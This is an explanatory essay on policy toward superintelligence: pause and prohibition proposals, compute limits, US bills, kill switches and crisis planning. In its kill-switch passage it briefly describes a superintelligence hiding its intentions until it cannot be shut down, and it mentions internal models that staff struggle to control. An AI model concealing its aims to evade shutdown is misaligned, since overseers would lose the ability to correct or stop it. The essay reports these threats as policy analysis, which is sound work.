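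Later the same month, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argued the opposite. wolajacy thinks two forces drive AI: the long-run improvement in computer chips (Moore's law) and a huge increase in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, which is fragile, so a pause would probably scare investors away and bring on an "AI winter", leaving only the improvement in chips. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

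This is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but a weaker reason to expect none. AI research slumped in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and funding returned both times. Better chips would also make a restart cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $1.25 billion after seven and a half years, and many more companies and governments could afford it.

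How much investment a pause destroys would depend on its design. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which a company stops training more capable models but moves its staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. The company would still sell products, and would resume training if its pause didn't persuade others to join. Investors who had paid for a race to superintelligence might still be disappointed, but a company with customers and experienced researchers could restart much faster than one that had shut down.

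Past cases only partly support Grace's argument. Her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), lists valuable technologies that people had held back over safety or ethics. One is a vaccine for strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban ended, as Grace's later argument would predict, but only after about three decades, even though nobody had forgotten the disease. Another example is human cloning, which has obvious uses but which hardly anyone pursues, even without a formal agreement between countries.

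Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could harden into a "permaban". He compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but puts it off each time the moment comes. Even rational decision-makers could keep delaying. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may sensibly prefer to wait a few decades, and by then another group with the same reasons will have replaced them. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with broad control over timing.

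Waiting for a good test can be better than launching now even if the pause is quite likely to become permanent. In the worked example, waiting for a perfect test is better unless the chance that the pause never ends is above about 54%. With a test that catches half of the dangerous designs, the limit is about 36%. Someone like wolajacy, who expects a pause to mean that superintelligence is never built, would launch in either case, while someone who agrees with Grace would wait.

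### How the costs grow with the length of a pause

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith accepts that delay costs lives and could leave humanity exposed to other dangers. He still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI a good deal as it approached superintelligence. He argues that opponents who admit survival might require restraint are in effect saying that, if it does, "our plan is to die". But he also says that attempts at restraint could in practice do more harm than good by concentrating power, helping authoritarian states, provoking a backlash, or letting progress build up and then arrive all at once.

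A backlash could follow even a short pause. In Bostrom's example, a pause comes too early, and people decide it was pointless and refuse to support a later one that they need. Regulators might also produce what he calls "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms and slow down useful products while the danger stays the same. Fewer people would die during a six-month pause (about 0.4% of the population) than during a long one, but even a six-month pause could use up political support that would be hard to win back.

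How much a pause would help authoritarian states depends on who pauses and for how long. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for whoever is ahead to pause and use the lead for safety work, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks leads are now only a few months long. A democracy that paused alone for five years would probably lose its lead to a rival that kept going, and Carlsmith's two-country race shows why a rival might keep going.

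Countries can avoid that by pausing together, but then they need a way to check that nobody is cheating. Carlsmith thinks this need is the main reason restraint concentrates power. Checking is harder if the countries also want safety research to continue, because someone must decide which experiments are safe and who may run them. In a pause of a few months, inspectors might only have to confirm that the largest data centres were idle, an arrangement Bostrom suggests for the United States and China. In a pause of decades, as chips improved and smaller machines became dangerous, inspectors would have to watch far more people. Bostrom fears such a system could eventually become totalitarian.

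Stored-up progress, or an *overhang*, also grows the longer a pause lasts. Suppose a ban stops companies from training larger models, but better chips and algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. A company that resumed after one year could train a model with three times the effective computing power, and after five years, 243 times. Society would then face a sudden leap in capability without the chance to learn from the models in between. In an extreme case, Bostrom writes, people could eventually run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control it. A ban that also covered chips and algorithms would limit the overhang, but would need still more enforcement.

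A pause that is too short may add very little safety. Bostrom hopes that a few months or years with a finished AGI would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping in the research. He doesn't believe developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and he thinks America's lead over China is far too short for it to slow down alone for as long as necessary. If he is right, a short pause won't be enough, and a longer one that could work brings the greatest dangers of concentrated power and of development never restarting.

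## Policies that follow from each view

Nobody can yet show that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be a catastrophe, so any policy on it has to settle what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers call this assigning the *burden of proof*, and the side that carries the burden loses when neither side can prove its case. In most countries, companies may build whatever AI they like unless a government finds a reason to stop them, so the burden falls on those who want to stop development. A prohibition that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe would shift the burden to those who want to build it.

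A government that puts the burden of proof on developers acts as if the worst case were true until it learns otherwise. Some policies depend heavily on that assumption, while others make sense even if the danger is small.

### Prohibition until safety is shown

The best-known demand for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which Hinton, Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed. It calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement is a single sentence, so it leaves open how to enforce the ban and who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

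*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI, tries to fill these gaps. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10²² would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

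Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could break the rules only slowly, taking a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

Limits on computing power wouldn't be enough alone. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in roughly four years a model trained at the lower limit would match one trained at the upper limit today. The agreement would therefore also ban research toward more capable general-purpose AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. MIRI's researchers say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think countries could check compliance through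 interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Proponents of an international agreement to limit computing power have doubts about their own plan. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist, and that a government might run a secret project. World leaders could then have to either let that project finish first or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. A new method that needed little computing power could also defeat the limits without warning. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, delivered about two years' worth of normal progress at once.

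The plan also assumes that governments act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it, which would take much more intrusive inspections. If Anthropic and OpenAI do have internal models that their staff struggle to control, someone may be close to training a dangerous model or may already have done so.

MIRI's researchers set the training limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit that was too high could be fatal. This is worst-case reasoning, but they also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify the agreement, and someone who reasons by expected value could accept that argument.

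In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne thought a ban was more likely to follow a serious accident than careful reflection, so by their estimate Miotti is asking politicians to take the less likely route. That route is also safer, because nobody can control how bad an accident will be.

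Sanders and Casar's bill goes further than the statement. It would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Axios calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. As of December 5, 2026, the bill has not become law.

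The bill includes a way to end the pause but not the ban. Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban, even if conclusive evidence showed that superintelligence was safe. Such a ban is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because it gives up the value of waiting for better evidence. It makes more sense to someone who thinks superintelligence would put too much power in too few hands even if it worked perfectly.

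### What proof could end a prohibition

The most direct evidence that a superintelligence is safe would come from testing one, which a prohibition forbids. People who want proof of danger before they accept any restrictions have the same problem, since the only conclusive proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would be a takeover. A mathematical proof of safety would avoid the need for a test, but someone would first have to define harm to people in mathematical terms.

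MIRI's researchers therefore ask for indirect evidence. Their possible conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment field with years of success in solving problems, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions are sensible, but the field would have built its record on weaker AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that such methods must work on the first try with superintelligence would still apply. Some risk would remain when the halt ended, and governments would have to decide how much to accept.

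How long a prohibition lasts would also depend on how "broad scientific consensus" is defined. If the rule were that half of AI researchers must put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 10%, the researchers in the 2023 survey already met it, since their median answer was 5%. They fell far short of a rule that nine in ten must put the risk below 1%. A prohibition might end at once under the first rule or last for generations under the second, though both rules fit some reading of the statement.

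### Building the brakes

Carlsmith wants companies and governments to be able to slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He calls this "building the brakes", and it is less drastic than an immediate halt. Even people who expect development to go well have reason to want this ability.

He thinks companies should have to make a *safety case*, a detailed argument that a particular system is safe. It should be at least as thorough as those regulators demand for nuclear power and commercial flight, and going ahead should be illegal until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards. The company would carry the burden of proof, but only for the next system it wanted to build, not for superintelligence in general.

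Carlsmith is relatively optimistic about rules within one country, because governments already exist partly to solve problems that private companies can't solve alone. International restraint is harder because no world government exists to enforce it, and he isn't sure one would be desirable. He suggests, among other measures, that rivals could build their data centres so that each could easily attack the other's if cooperation broke down. He also disagrees with advocates who would drop technical safety research to campaign for restraint.

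In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In response, members of Congress proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors.

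Another bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The switch should work on today's AI if someone notices the danger quickly. It would offer much less protection against the kind of superintelligence MIRI expects, one that hides its intentions until nobody can switch it off.

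### The bills before Congress

Three broader proposals would give the US government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the newsletter Transformer. None of the proposals is law as of December 5, 2026.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
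| **Status** | Discussion draft | Announced December 3 | Revised version |
| **Who tests models** | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| **What developers must do** | Meet government safety standards | Get approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Targeted News Service published Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan later revised, treated a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the benefits outweighed it. That standard is close to an expected-value test and far less strict than requiring developers to first prove superintelligence safe.

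Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the rules would cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

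Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, from about one working week to 32 working weeks. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes them as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". So for the first 18 months the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, and only after that would companies have to show that they met the standards.

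Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as far from consensus. Democrats take control in January, but President Trump could veto anything they pass.

### Resilience, and what the Trump administration does

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer strengthening society's defences to restraining AI. Their policy depends less on the worst case than any other in this dispute, because better computer security and screening of orders for dangerous genetic material would be useful even if nobody built superintelligence. MIRI's researchers support such defences but think they won't be enough. They write that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have AI that can break into critical systems before defenders finish securing them.

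The Trump administration has also rejected strong regulation, at least in words. In November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

The administration's actions are more restrictive. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of leading models before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. In August, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration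 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The White House has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Developers in this system may face a heavy burden of proof without knowing what would satisfy it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the current approach into law. Even people who oppose new restrictions might prefer such a law, because a published standard is easier to meet or to challenge in court.

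### Planning without agreed probabilities

Governments can also prepare for a crisis before anyone agrees how likely it is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, advise American officials to treat forecasts of AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. Those planners ask whether such a war is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and then work out what they would do, without waiting for consensus on its probability. Plans for harder scenarios are often useful in easier ones as well.

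Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance what would make them change course. Their examples include AI that can finish several-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The leading models METR has tested already succeed half the time on tasks that amount to about a week's work, and Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. These measures don't match the proposed triggers exactly, but AI could meet both triggers within months.

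Britain's planning rules make this kind of preparation difficult. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than one in 100,000 in a year. Spread over 20 years, the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% comes to one in 400 a year, which is 250 times the minimum. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% comes to one in 200,000 a year, which is half the minimum. Officials would therefore have to choose between the experts' estimates before they could list the risk, and the two-year limit could exclude it anyway.

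A familiar risk with an agreed probability can also mislead planners. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the planners preparing for it didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking what abilities a government would need. They wrote varied scenarios for four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks) and rated government abilities against them. They then ranked the abilities under several decision rules, including one that favoured abilities that helped without backfiring and one based only on the worst scenarios.

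Most of the rules ranked the measures in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The main exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI already in use met it in 32%. Preparing for extinction-level scenarios as well as lesser global catastrophes added just one family of abilities, those for containing computing power, models, AI already in use, and infrastructure.

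If these results hold up, a government could start preparing before it decided how cautious to be. But the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the ranking is very tentative. Discouragingly, some loss-of-control scenarios in the pilot required 12 of the 13 abilities, and a gap in any one of them would ruin the response.

### Whether international law already requires regulation

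Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, states can't use a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction. They add that human rights law obliges states to protect people's lives, including from private companies. They conclude that these two duties together require governments to act even though nobody knows the probability of extinction. They note that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty directly addresses that danger.

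The first step is the weaker one. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues also rely on broad agreement that the risk of extinction is above zero. But almost any risk is above zero, so this agreement doesn't show that the threat is realistic, as Gardiner requires.

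Even if the duty exists, it doesn't determine which rules governments should adopt. The United States could claim that voluntary testing was enough, and no court could easily force it to do more. If a pause delayed a cure, a patient who needed it could also appeal to the right to life. The argument is more useful to a government that already wants to regulate AI and needs a legal justification than to anyone trying to force an unwilling government to act.

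### Whether restraint is possible

Governments have given up powerful technologies before, which counts against the common objection to all these restrictions that people never do so. They have considered or started more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's design for a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. In the early 1990s the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop machines that think and moved the money to more practical computing.

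People probably underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that countries didn't build. But countries dropped some of these projects because they were too expensive or didn't work, which doesn't count as restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as dangerous.

AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Many of the abandoned projects would have taken years to produce anything useful, and a single institution often controlled them. AI companies can sell each new model, and many of them are competing. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, but none followed. However, advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments a way to restrict its development.

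A treaty without inspections could fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. This supports MIRI's emphasis on verification, though it also suggests that a determined government will try to cheat. History shows that restraint is possible, but not that governments could restrain AI for decades.

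Public opinion might help. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next American president to back an AI slowdown.

### What people at 2% and 90% could both support

Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both want brakes. Take the values from the earlier worked example (+100 for success, −1,000 for catastrophe and +5 for a safe pause), and suppose brakes would stop half of all dangerous systems in time. The expected values are then:

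| | Risk of 2% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Build without brakes | 78 | −890 |
| Build with brakes | 88 | −438 |
| Pause now | 5 | 5 |

Being able to slow or stop development makes building superintelligence more likely to go well under both views. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% would build with that ability in place, while someone who puts it at 90% would pause now and consider the ability to stop later a poor substitute.

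They would also design the brakes differently. Suppose the brakes sometimes stop a safe system by mistake, and nobody ever restarts it. For the person at 2%, the brakes do more harm than good if they stop more than about 11% of safe systems, while the person at 90% would accept them even if they stopped every safe system. An appeals process and a quick second test would therefore make brakes much more attractive to the person at 2%, provided a dangerous system couldn't pass the second test too.

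Both views could support rules that mainly help people notice danger and respond to it. Companies could report serious incidents, protect their logs from tampering and give outside evaluators enough access to test models properly. They could also disclose how much of their research AI does. Governments could rehearse who would shut down a rogue model and under what legal authority, and could screen orders for the ingredients of biological weapons. A 2% chance of extinction would justify the expense of these measures, and they don't require anyone to stop building AI.

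Licensing is more divisive because support for it depends on the standard a model has to meet. The person at 2% might accept a test like the one in the original FRONTIER Act, which weighs benefits against risks. The person at 90% would want a safety case that hardly any company could make today. They would disagree outright about an immediate halt to more capable AI and a prohibition with no realistic way to end it.

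Restrictions on research could divide them most. The person at 2% would find it outrageous for officials to question scientists about their ideas to prevent a disaster that probably won't happen. The person at 90% would reply that, without such restrictions, better algorithms could make the limits on computing power useless within a few years.
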